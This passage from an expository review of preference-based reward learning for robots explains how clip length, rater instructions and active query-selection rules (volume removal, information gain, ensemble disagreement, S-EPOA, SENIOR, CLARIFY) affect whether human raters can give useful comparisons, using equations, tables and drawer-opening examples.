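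### What equal-length clips leave out

A reward model that assumes people judge by return can still fit their answers when they judge by regret. In the drawer example, it can do so by scoring each move 0 and each wait −1, although the true reward is lower for moving than for waiting. These scores are advantages, which measure how much each action changes the best total that the robot can still expect. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) investigates what happens when researchers treat such scores as rewards.

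The drawer example shows one way this can go wrong. A robot that picks the highest-scoring action at each step will open the drawer, as it should. If we add 2 to every score, a move earns 2 and a wait earns 1. Each four-step clip gains 8 points, so the gap between clips stays the same and the new scores fit the answers just as well. But a robot that maximises its total score now does best by never opening the drawer, because it stops earning points once the drawer is open.

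Knox and colleagues show that any return-based reward model has this weakness if tasks can end at different times and all clips have the same length. They remedy this by including clips in which the task ends early and fixing the reward after the end at zero. Adding a constant to the reward at every step before the task ends then changes the difference in return between a clip that ends early and one that doesn't.

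Including pairs with early endings made a large difference with the human answers. Knox and colleagues measured performance on a scale where 1 is the best possible and 0 is what random actions achieve. With the full dataset, the return-based and regret-based models both scored above 0.9. Without those pairs, the regret-based model scored 0.999, but the return-based model fell to −12.7. Discarding attempts that finish before the clip is full may therefore remove the only evidence that finishing is good.

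### Varying the length in simulation

Knox and colleagues also tested segments of 1 to 20 steps on 30 randomly generated versions of the delivery game. They used scripted teachers that compared segments by either return or regret, and trained each reward model on answers from the teacher that matched the model's assumption.

Longer segments clearly helped the return-based model when the answers had no noise and helped it somewhat when they were noisy. Length made little difference for the regret-based model. With 20-step segments and no noise, the two models performed about equally well. The drawer example would suggest this pattern, since a longer segment is more likely to include the outcome that a return-based model depends on.

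The comparison favors long segments because it holds the number of answers fixed, not the time people would need to give them. Unlike a scripted teacher, a person might take longer to answer a 20-step question than a one-step question and might lose track of how the clip began. Under the weights of *B-Pref*'s Myopic teacher, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the total weight, so lengthening the clip would add little to what such a rater judges.

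### Telling raters what to judge

A designer can try to get raters to follow the formula instead of changing the formula to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same kind of delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some participants the return or regret of each clip, trained others to calculate one of these, and changed only the question for a third group.

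| Change to the interface | People per group | Shift towards return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's return or regret | 39–43 | yes | yes |
| Train people on the game they will judge | 10 | yes | yes |
| Train people on one game, then use another | 10 | yes | none |
| Change the question | 9 | small | small, not significant |

Showing the numbers is mainly a proof of concept, because a system that could calculate them would not need to learn a reward. Training is practical but tiring. Participants trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game exhausted the regret group.

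Changing the wording of the question takes almost no effort. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret. The effects were small and not always as intended. In a version of the game with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to the expected outcome, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

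Training people to follow the formula more closely did not always produce a better reward model. People trained to judge by return followed it more closely, but the return-based model learned less well from their answers than from untrained people's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the right reward with the return formula. In the experiment with two games, untrained people followed regret more closely than people trained on return followed return, which suggests that changing the formula may be easier than changing how people judge.

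When a robot clip is short, the wording of the instructions effectively tells raters whether to count what will probably happen after the cut. "Immediate outcomes" would be an odd instruction for the four-step drawer clips because neither robot has achieved anything yet. Unlike participants in the delivery game, raters watching a gripper don't have a known price for each move. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave tests on robots to future work.

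### Learning from the clip as a whole

Long clips also make it hard to work out which steps earned the answer. Most methods train on whole segments and then use the learned score of each single step to improve the policy, even though the answers constrain only the total. In *PAWS*, Taranovic and colleagues avoid using single-step scores in this way. They first learn an advantage for each step, using the Bradley-Terry formula on the segment totals. They then train the policy to imitate the recorded segments, giving each segment the weight

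$$w = e^{A/\lambda}$$

where $A$ is the segment's total advantage and $\lambda$ controls how selective the imitation is. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy imitates a segment with a total of 2 about 7.4 times as strongly as one with a total of 0. Every step within a segment has the same weight, so PAWS does not try to pick out the good moments.

On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 scripted answers each, PAWS succeeded 78% of the time on average, compared with 73.5% for Preference Transformer, the best earlier method. When Taranovic and colleagues used the same kind of advantage model but weighted each step separately, success fell to 63–67%, depending on the network type.

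When segments were one step long, PAWS and the single-step version updated the policy identically. As segments grew to about 16 steps, the single-step version became much worse, and it stayed poor at greater lengths, while PAWS remained fairly stable. To keep the amount of robot data about equal, the researchers used 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments but 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments. If human raters took about the same time for each answer, halving the length in this way would nearly double their work.

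In another test, Taranovic and colleagues trained the advantage model on 64-step segments and then cut those segments into shorter pieces for the policy update. Success fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. So even when people have judged long clips, using the model's scores for small parts of them can lose much of the benefit.

These results depend on how the clips were made. Taranovic and colleagues took them from four policies ranging from poor to expert, so a clip was usually good or bad throughout. They acknowledge that PAWS is less effective when a clip mixes good and bad actions. If a robot knocks over a cup and then opens the drawer perfectly, a high total for the clip would make the policy imitate both actions. The same problem arises with Robot A in the first table, which reaches well but grasps poorly.

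The human test was smaller. Ten people who were not authors of the paper each compared 50 pairs for each of two tasks, giving 500 comparisons per task. Each training run used one person's answers.

| Method | Button press | Door opening |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the clips without using preferences | 45% | 74% |
| Preference Transformer | 55% | 77% |
| PAWS with a Transformer | 57% | 82% |
| PAWS with a simpler network | 56% | 86% |

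On door opening, PAWS with the simpler network did significantly better than all six comparison methods, although its advantage over Preference Transformer was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. On button pressing, the three best results are too close to rank. Fifty forced choices from one person were enough to improve on plain imitation. But the study compares training methods, so it doesn't show whether the participants would have answered more accurately with shorter or longer clips.

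### The missing test with people

No published study appears to have directly tested how clip length affects people's skip rates or agreement. Taranovic and colleagues argue that people can't compare long trajectories reliably and that single steps give them too little context. Both claims are plausible, but their experiments on length used scripted labels, as did those of Knox and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues timed real people but did not report how often those people skipped or agreed at each length. Mu and colleagues designed *S-EPOA* around segments that show different skills, but their human experiments used a fixed segment length of 1.5 seconds.

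In a simple test, researchers could cut the same pairs of robot attempts to one, three and ten seconds, show each version to different people, and record their answers, skips and response times. As the clips get longer, skips should fall if unclear clips are the main problem, while skips and disagreements should rise if trade-offs are. Both could happen on the same task. For example, drawer attempts could become easier to judge until the drawer opens, then harder once the clip also shows how it slammed. The best clip length would then depend mainly on the task.

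## Why does choosing the most uncertain pairs produce unanswerable questions?

A thousand clips of a robot arm make 499,500 possible pairs, and a rater may have time to compare only a few hundred. Many systems therefore select which pairs to show the rater, a method called active learning. A common rule is to select the pairs whose answers are hardest to predict, because a predictable answer provides little new information.

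A rater's answer can be hard to predict for two reasons. The program may not have enough data on the rater's preferences, such as whether they want a drawer opened fast or gently. The rater can easily answer that by comparing a fast clip with a gentle one. Or the two clips may be nearly identical, in which case the rater has to guess, and no program can predict a guess. A rule that selects pairs only because their predictions are close to 50/50 doesn't distinguish between these cases.

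### Volume removal

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık et al.) showed how badly choosing the most uncertain pairs can go wrong with volume removal, a popular selection rule. The program keeps a large set of candidate reward functions, each weighted by its plausibility. After every answer, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate. The rule picks the pair expected to remove the most total weight.

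Let $\bar p$ be the predicted probability that the rater prefers segment 1, averaged over the candidates. If the rater does prefer it, a share $1-\bar p$ of the weight disappears. If the rater prefers segment 2, the share is $\bar p$. The expected loss is therefore

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\,\bar p = 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

This score is never more than 0.5, which it reaches when $\bar p = 0.5$. If both clips show the same trajectory, every candidate gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so $\bar p = 0.5$ and the pair gets the highest possible score. But either answer halves the weight of every candidate, which leaves their relative plausibility unchanged, so the program learns nothing.

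Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because search programs tend to get stuck before they find this solution. The pairs they find can still be very hard to judge. In the paper's example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. A reliable answer to a comparison of 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second would rule out half of the speeds, but a person watching the two clips couldn't see the difference. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), describing *APReL*, a software library of selection methods, also note that volume removal often presents very similar trajectories.

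An "About Equal" button helps only a little. With three answers, the highest possible score is 0.67. Under the threshold model with $\delta = 1$, a trajectory compared with itself scores 0.64. A pair scores only 0.52 when half the candidates predict a gap of 5 in one direction and half predict the same gap in the other, even though its answer would be far more useful.

### Subtracting the rater's uncertainty

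Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing pairs by information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward function. The unit is the bit, and the measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an answer with probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit at 50/50, 0.29 bits at 95/5 and zero when the answer is certain.

Let $\omega$ be the rater's reward function and $q$ the answer. Bayes' rule gives $P(\omega \mid q)/P(\omega) = P(q \mid \omega)/P(q)$, so a question about the reward function becomes a question about answers:

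$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(\omega \mid q)}{P(\omega)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(q \mid \omega)}{P(q)}\right] = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[H(q \mid \omega)\right]$$

Here $H(q)$ is the robot's uncertainty about the rater's answer. The subtracted term is the rater's own uncertainty, which is how unpredictable the answer would still be if the robot knew the rater's reward function.

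The table shows both rules applied to four pairs, each of which the robot predicts at 50/50. For the drawer, half of the candidates rank the fast clip higher and half the gentle one, and the rater's answer matches their preference 95% of the time. For the plate, return falls by 1 point for each metre per second away from the rater's favourite speed.

| Pair | Volume removal | Robot's uncertainty | Rater's uncertainty | Information gain |
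|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical drawer clips | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Plate at 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Fast or gentle drawer | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Plate at 2 or 8 m/s | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.24 bits | 0.76 bits |

Both plate questions split the range at 5 metres per second, but the one with the wider gap between speeds is worth about a hundred times as much, because most people would know which of its two speeds they preferred.

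*Beyond Labels* (2026) uses the same subtraction outside robotics, to choose questions about words. This makes the program less likely to ask about neutral words such as "table", where most of the uncertainty comes from inconsistent human labels.

In simulations, information gain learned the reward faster than volume removal on all four of Bıyık and colleagues' tasks, with or without the "About Equal" button. It also produced far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random pairs. Much of its advantage in ease of answering therefore comes from avoiding the bad questions that volume removal selects.

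### Why good questions become harder

Choosing questions by information gain reduced wrong answers most in the early questions, and a drawer example suggests why. Suppose a fully open drawer is worth 10 points, a half-open drawer is worth 5, and gentle motion adds an unknown bonus. The rater compares a drawer slammed fully open with one gently opened halfway.

At first, the bonus could be 0 or 10, with equal probability. The gap is 5 points one way or the other, the rater picks the preferred clip 99% of the time, and the answer provides 0.94 bits of information. Later, the robot has narrowed the bonus to either 4.5 or 5.5. The gap is now half a point, the rater picks the preferred clip 62% of the time, and the answer provides 0.04 bits. Changing how far the drawers open doesn't produce a better question, because the gaps under the two remaining possibilities always differ by 1 point. The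 most informative question left is a trade-off that the rater can barely decide.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a comparison as informative when the options differ greatly in features and the outcome isn't nearly certain. Once a program has a rough estimate of what the rater wants, clips that look very different but have similar value fit that description. Choosing pairs by information gain therefore avoids near-identical pairs better than it avoids pairs that involve trade-offs.

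One remedy is to stop asking questions when none would be informative enough. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its cost. With a cost of 0.1 bits, the program asks the early drawer question and skips the late one. The cost can also depend on the pair. One version assigns a lower cost when the clips differ mainly in a single feature, which should make trade-offs less common. The rule stopped close to the best point in all four simulated tasks, but they had tuned the cost on other simulated users. With real raters, a designer would have to decide how much information gain justifies asking a question.

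### How people rated the questions

Bıyık and colleagues also tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants judged a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and twelve judged a real Fetch robot arm. Each person first ranked the task's features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen each question. After every question, they rated how easy the choice had been on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

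At the end, participants in the simulations saw the best trajectory under each learned reward and rated which one suited them better. The Fetch group skipped this step because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long.

| Result in favour of information gain | Car | Tossing robot | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier choices | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 |
| Fewer indistinguishable pairs | p < 0.05 | p < 0.005 | not significant |
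| Better final behaviour | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 | not asked |

The final ratings matter most, because easy questions are of little use if the robot learns less from them. Without an "About Equal" button, people had to guess on indistinguishable pairs, and those guesses went into the learned reward. This probably hurt volume removal more, since it produced more such pairs. A tie or skip button might remove some of its disadvantage. The study also had no random pairs for comparison, and ranking the features beforehand may have settled some trade-offs.

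### When the model of the rater is wrong

The program calculates the rater's uncertainty from a formula for how people choose, usually the Bradley-Terry model, rather than observing it. Bıyık and colleagues name this reliance on a formula as the main limitation of their method. The formula depends only on the trajectories' returns, so it predicts an easy choice whenever the returns are far apart.

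Suppose the robot's elbow hides the handle in both drawer clips. The formula still predicts a 95% consistent answer, so the program calculates an expected gain of 0.71 bits and asks the question. The rater guesses, and the program treats the guess as 95% reliable. Its confidence in one half of the candidates rises from 50% to 95%, even though the guess provided no information. If the formula accounted for the elbow blocking the view in half of such clips, it would predict an answer that is only 72.5% consistent. The expected gain would then be 0.15 bits, and the program would probably choose another question.

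*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each query its own rationality constant $\beta$. The researchers set it before the robot asks, based on which features they expect the person to pay attention to. Information gain is then higher for trajectories that differ in the features the comparisons are meant to teach. This helps only if the researchers have guessed correctly.

### Ensemble disagreement

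Neural reward models have too many parameters for a program to track every plausible version. A common shortcut is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and ask the rater about the pairs on which they disagree most. Christiano and colleagues had each model predict which segment the rater would prefer and chose the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance across the models.

Which pairs count as most uncertain depends on whether disagreement is measured over the models' predicted labels or their predicted probabilities. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses the variance of the predicted labels, so each model's prediction counts as a vote for one segment. The table compares this with the variance of the predicted probabilities for two reward models and two pairs.

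| Predicted chance that segment 1 wins | Variance of votes | Variance of probabilities | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 bits |
| 95% and 5% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.71 bits |

Votes lack the subtraction that makes information gain work. Two models that are practically undecided count as being in complete disagreement. Probabilities do better, because their variance contains a similar subtraction:

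$$\text{Var}(p) = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]$$

The last term is the average noise that the models predict in the rater's answer. This version still fails when the models make confident predictions from differences the rater can't see. If one network adds 3 points for a few extra millimetres of reach and another subtracts 3 points, they predict about a 95% and a 5% chance that the rater will prefer the longer reach. Selecting by disagreement or by information gain then picks a pair that looks identical to the rater. Networks can learn these opposite scores from earlier pairs on which raters were forced to guess.

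Hejna and Sadigh added a skip button in response to such look-alike pairs. Mu and colleagues' *CLARIFY* still uses disagreement, but only after a filter that favours clearly distinguishable pairs.

Christiano and colleagues called their method of choosing pairs by disagreement "a crude approximation" and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. They would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of the information. Unanswerable questions can't explain the worse performance, because the comparison used a scripted teacher that could judge every pair from the true reward. Choosing by disagreement may also favour unusual behaviour, leaving the reward model with too few examples of ordinary behaviour, though the paper doesn't test this. With human raters, any such problem would be in addition to the unanswerable pairs.

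### Questions that affect what the robot does

An easy, informative question can still waste the rater's time. Suppose a robot will work in a kitchen where a wall blocks any approach to the drawer from the left. A system that selects questions by information gain may still ask whether the rater prefers an approach from the left or from above, because the answer reduces uncertainty about the reward function.

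Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify what the program should learn. The designer supplies a function $f(\omega, \omega')$ that measures how well two reward functions agree, for example on how they rank trajectories in the kitchen. The program then picks the pair with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_q P(q)\;\mathbb{E}\left[f(\omega,\omega') \mid q\right]$$

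For each possible answer $q$, the program draws two reward functions that would be plausible after that answer and measures their agreement, $f$. A high score means the remaining candidates would mostly agree on what matters. Information gain is the special case in which $f$ is the log-probability of a reward function after the answer. The general version also avoids near-identical pairs, because people can only guess between them. A guess leaves the candidates unchanged, so it can't improve their agreement.

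In one experiment, the program had to learn where a robot arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient. It asked about one model of arm, and the researchers tested the learned reward on another. Over 100 runs, all three versions of $f$ did better than information gain. But the raters were simulated, and about 95% of their answers matched the true reward, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people would find the questions easier.

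An earlier method by Wilde, Kulić and Smith, which Ellis and colleagues review, shows the rater the best trajectories under two plausible reward functions. It picks the two functions for which mistaking one for the other would lose the most reward. Such pairs should be easy to judge, because each function scores its own best trajectory much higher than the other. However, the program must be able to find the best trajectory for any reward function, which is difficult for many robots.

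### Active selection against random pairs

Zhou and Biyik compared active and random selection of pairs for training neural reward models. They used twelve simulated tasks, including walking, running, twirling a pen and moving through a maze. After eight initial answers, each method could select up to 60 more pairs of 50-step segments from a pool of 150,000. A scripted teacher answered using the Bradley-Terry formula and got roughly 5–15% of the answers wrong.

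The researchers tried five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. The table shows how much better choosing pairs by information gain did than choosing them at random, scored by how quickly the model learned to predict new answers.

| How the program estimates uncertainty | Gain over random pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | +0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the trained weights) | +0.04 | 0.011 |
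| Sampling many versions of the last layer | +0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Kalman filter (Zhou and Biyik's own method) | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of the network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection helped the ensemble most, but the Kalman filter and last-layer sampling learned best overall. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or predictive entropy, the Kalman filter and last-layer sampling did no better than they had with random pairs. Predictive entropy is the robot's uncertainty without the rater's uncertainty subtracted. Across all five methods, information gain was the best selection rule, followed by disagreement and then entropy, as we would expect if subtracting the rater's uncertainty matters.

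Faster reward learning didn't lead to better robots in this experiment. Policies trained on the different reward models all performed about equally well.

The advantage of active selection also disappeared when Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced labels for the twelve tasks. None of the five methods did better with active selection than with random pairs, and none predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd included people with different preferences, which their models can't represent. The selection rules may also have chosen pairs that people found hard to judge. The scripted teacher had followed the same formula that information gain uses to predict the rater's uncertainty, and the crowd may not have. Giving one person both actively selected and random pairs, with a skip button, would help separate these explanations.

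## How can a system pick pairs that people can tell apart?

To keep unanswerable pairs away from raters, a program has to predict whether people will see a difference between the two clips. It can base this prediction on how well each behaviour is likely to score, how the gripper moves, or which earlier pairs raters skipped.

### Comparing different skills

*S-EPOA* (Mu and colleagues) shows why ensemble disagreement favours close pairs. Suppose two reward models' estimates of the gap between two segments differ by 2 points. If they predict gaps of −1 and 1, they give segment 1 a 27% and a 73% chance of winning, a variance of 0.053. If they predict 4 and 6, the chances are 98.2% and 99.8%, and the variance is 0.00006. The estimates differ by the same amount in both cases, but the variance is almost 900 times as high for the close pair.

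S-EPOA therefore starts by giving the robot a wide range of behaviour to compare. Before anyone gives feedback, the robot practises a set of skills, which are distinct ways of behaving. The policy receives a code $z$ for each skill, and the program rewards it for reaching state $s$ by

$$r = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s)$$

The first term is high when the state is typical of that skill, and the second adds more when the state is rare overall. One skill might sweep the arm to the left while another lifts it.

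Once feedback begins, a separate network predicts how much learned reward each skill would collect. The program samples pairs of segments from different skills and sends the rater those with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = (1+G)(1+V)$$

Here $G$ is the difference between the two skills' predicted returns and $V$ is the ensemble disagreement, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. A pair scores 2 if either value is 1 and the other is 0. A pair with $G = 0.7$ and $V = 0.6$ scores 2.7, so the formula favours pairs that have some of each.

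But $G$ measures only predicted return, so it can miss differences that a person would see. If a clip that approaches the handle from the left and one that approaches from above have the same predicted return, $G$ is zero even though the clips look quite different. $G$ is also unreliable early on, when the reward model has been trained on few answers.

Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA with a scripted teacher that answers at random when two trajectories have similar returns. On two-legged running, the teacher could tell apart 24% of the pairs picked by disagreement and 46% of those picked by S-EPOA. On cheetah run, the share rose from 33% to 48%. The increases were much smaller on four-legged walking (36% to 38%) and four-legged running (25% to 29%). So even with S-EPOA, more than half of the labels were random on every task.

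The robots still learned better than with earlier methods on most tasks, over five runs each. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, since S-EPOA's robots practised for 500,000 to a million steps and PEBBLE's for 9,000. When Mu and colleagues tested the parts separately on four-legged running, practising skills helped considerably with either way of choosing pairs, and choosing by skill added a further gain. S-EPOA also learned faster on that task when the teacher made no mistakes, so avoiding wrong labels is not its only benefit.

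### Choosing clips by movement

For robot arms, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, choose clips by how the gripper moves. The program estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster within each clip. If the gripper hardly moves, its positions lie on top of one another and the density is high. Adding up the density $f$ at every position $p$ in both clips gives the pair's motion score:

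$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_{p \in 1} f_1(p) + \sum_{p \in 2} f_2(p)}$$

The program keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. For each clip in these pairs, it finds the main direction of movement with principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the clip's positions vary most. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the two directions in each pair and picks the pairs with the lowest values. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

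The published formula can treat similar movements as different when their cosine is negative. Principal component analysis finds a line but not which way the gripper travelled along it, so the program could represent the same movement with an arrow pointing either way. Two nearly identical approaches to the handle could then get a cosine of −1 and count as the most different pair available. The software may orient the arrows consistently to prevent this, but the paper doesn't describe such a step.

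The motion score can also reject useful comparisons. One motionless clip makes the total density high, so the program tends to drop pairs that compare a frozen arm with one reaching for the drawer. Any rater could judge those pairs. The program also tends to drop clips of the grasp, because the gripper stays still while its fingers close.

Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs of each. Adding it to MRN raised average success from 54% to 97%, and adding it to PEBBLE raised it from 53% to 86%. These gains include the effect of a second component, which rewards the robot for exploring rarely visited states that raters favour. In separate tests on MRN, each component helped on its own. Choosing pairs by movement mattered most for locking a door, and the exploration reward mattered most for pressing a handle.

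On a real arm, the best SENIOR policy opened a door in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 for the best of the other methods. However, all the preferences came from a scripted teacher that could rank any pair correctly, so the selected pairs must have helped for some reason other than being easier to judge, perhaps because they covered more varied movement. Ni and colleagues did not test whether people find these pairs easier to judge.

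### Learning from skipped pairs

*CLARIFY*, by Mu and colleagues, uses raters' skips to learn which pairs are hard to tell apart. It is designed for robots that learn from a fixed dataset, so it can choose among existing clips but can't create more varied ones.

An encoder network turns each segment into a point $z$ in a 16-dimensional space, called its embedding. After an initial batch of random queries, two losses arrange the points. The ambiguity loss pulls the segments in skipped pairs together and pushes those in answered pairs apart:

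$$L_{\text{amb}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}\,\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}\,\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert$$

This loss ignores which segment the rater preferred, and on its own it can squeeze all the skipped segments into one point. The quadrilateral loss adds the preferences by taking two answered pairs at a time. With $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser of one pair, and $w'$ and $l'$ for those of the other, it is

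$$L_{\text{quad}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z_w - z_{w'}\rVert + \lVert z_l - z_{l'}\rVert - \lVert z_w - z_{l'}\rVert - \lVert z_{w'} - z_l\rVert\big]$$

For any two answered pairs, training moves the winners closer together, the losers closer together, and each winner away from the other pair's loser. One hundred answers provide 4,950 such combinations, which makes overfitting less likely.

The quadrilateral loss can misplace individual clips. If a clip worth 2 points beats one worth 1, and a clip worth 9 beats one worth 8, the loss pulls the 2 towards the 9 and away from the 8, even though 2 is closer to 8. Over many comparisons this should average out, because good clips win more often than poor ones. Mu and colleagues checked this by giving 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 random starting positions. The quadrilateral loss alone arranged them in a smooth progression from low to high.

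Skips caused by the camera are less likely to correct themselves. If the robot's elbow always hides the grasp, raters will skip pairs with one successful and one failed grasp, and the ambiguity loss will pull the two outcomes together.

To choose new queries, the program groups candidate pairs by the distance between their embeddings. For each distance, it estimates the share $c$ of pairs that raters could answer. It then averages two weights, one proportional to $\max(0, 2c-1)$ and the other to $c/(1-c)$, each scaled to add up to 1. Finally, it uses rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects candidates at random so that the accepted pairs follow the averaged weights. The table shows an example with three distances.

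| Distance between embeddings | Share of candidates | Raters could answer | Weight | Share after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 20% | 0.01 | 4% |
| Medium | 40% | 60% | 0.17 | 44% |
| Long | 10% | 90% | 0.82 | 53% |

The share of pairs that raters can answer rises from 43% to 74%, while pairs of medium difficulty still make up nearly half of the sample. The program sends the rater the accepted pairs with the most ensemble disagreement.

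### How much clearer were the questions?

Mu and colleagues compared CLARIFY with OPRL, which selects by disagreement alone, and with a plain reward model that doesn't. Their scripted teacher skips a pair when the returns differ by less than a set fraction of an average segment's return. The paper calls this fraction the skip rate, though it isn't the share of pairs skipped. At a skip rate of 0.5, the teacher could tell apart the following shares of pairs:

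| Task | CLARIFY | Plain reward model | OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 47% | 32% |
| Hammering | 63% | 50% | 13% |
| Sweeping an object into a target area | 69% | 37% | 26% |
| Walking | 47% | 36% | 16% |

Much of CLARIFY's lead over OPRL therefore comes from avoiding the close pairs that disagreement-based selection picks. CLARIFY's lead over the plain model is smaller, though still large on two of the four tasks.

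The next table shows how well the robots performed over six runs. The numbers are success rates, except for walking, where they are returns.

| Task | CLARIFY, skip rate 0.5 | OPRL, 0.5 | CLARIFY, 0.7 | OPRL, 0.7 | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 78% | 57% | 79% | 63% | 77% |
| Opening a drawer | 84% | 73% | 79% | 47% | 99% |
| Hammering | 27% | 15% | 29% | 5% | 72% |
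| Inserting a peg | 24% | 22% | 23% | 24% | 88% |
| Sweeping | 68% | 61% | 60% | 52% | 79% |
| Walking | 796 | 646 | 817 | 664 | 830 |

CLARIFY had the best average of the six preference-based methods on each of the nine tasks at a skip rate of 0.5, and on eight of them at 0.7. Some of the leads were small compared with the variation between runs, and clearer questions barely helped with inserting a peg. The comparison was also unfavourable to LiRE, which normally treats close pairs as ties and learns from them, but here had to discard them. On three tasks, Mu and colleagues used better robot data than LiRE's own experiments had used, so that the methods would not all fail when the teacher skipped pairs.

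Most of the embedding's benefit seems to come from the preferences, not the skips. On the sweeping task, success was 40% with neither the quadrilateral loss nor the ambiguity loss, 62% with the quadrilateral loss alone and 68% with both. On the dial task, adding the ambiguity loss to the quadrilateral loss raised success from 71% to 78%. With so few runs, chance could produce gains of about 6 points.

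The human test used the walking task, with three runs of 100 queries for each method.

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs answered | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that agreed with the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Return of the trained robot | 421 | 266 |

Per 100 queries, CLARIFY produced about 55 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, while OPRL produced about 36 correct and 18 wrong. CLARIFY's robots still scored only about half as high as those trained with 200 scripted queries. The results are encouraging, but they come from three runs with the authors as raters, so they don't establish how much other people would benefit.

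### What easy pairs leave out

Picking only the clearest pairs can reduce task success. When Mu and colleagues always chose pairs at the distances where answers were most likely, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task. They suggest that the chosen pairs were too much alike, making the data less diverse, but they did not measure diversity directly.

On the sweeping task, the clearest pairs even did worse than OPRL's choices, which led to 61% success although the teacher skipped about three-quarters of them. OPRL also did better than the plain reward model on all nine tasks, despite getting fewer answers on the four tasks with published shares. A smaller number of informative answers can evidently be worth more than a larger number of easy ones. (A second table in the paper contradicts this by giving the plain model much higher scores, but its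 averages for 1,000 queries exactly match OPRL's in the main results, so the column is probably mislabelled.)

Easy pairs can miss a preference about grip force. Suppose opening a drawer is worth 10 points and a gentle grip, which protects the handle, is worth 2. Every labelled pair compares an open drawer with a closed one. In half the pairs, the successful robot gripped gently and the failed one gripped hard, and in the other half the grips were reversed. The table compares the true reward with a mistaken model that gives the 2 points to a hard grip.

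| Pair | True gap | Gap in the mistaken model |
|---|---|---|
| Opened gently, or failed with a hard grip | 12 | 8 |
| Opened with a hard grip, or failed gently | 8 | 12 |
| Opened gently, or opened with a hard grip | 2 | −2 |

If the first two kinds of pair are equally common, both models fit the answers equally well. Only the third kind distinguishes them, and a single answer in favour of the gentle grip would produce a gradient of magnitude 0.88 on the mistaken model. But if the average segment earns 5 points, a skip rate of 0.5 would exclude this pair, because its gap of 2 is below the threshold of 2.5. A robot trained on the mistaken model would open the drawer every time and damage the handle.

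Even a visible difference can go unlabelled if raters never get to compare it. Hejna and Sadigh point out that a simulated robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, without grasping the handle. If raters only compare closed doors with open ones, their answers give little reason to prefer the careful method.

### Hard to see or unimportant?

A filter should treat a difference that people can't see differently from one that they don't care about. The drawer task has examples of every combination:

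| | Matters a lot | Matters little |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | The drawer opens or stays shut | The gripper approaches from the left or from above |
| Hard to see | The grip is gentle or damages the handle | The gripper's path differs by a few millimetres in open space |

Only pairs in the bottom right are safe to discard. The designer needs a better display for the grip, such as a close-up or a force reading beside the video. The direction of approach is worth asking about at least once, because an "equally good" answer trains the reward model to ignore it.

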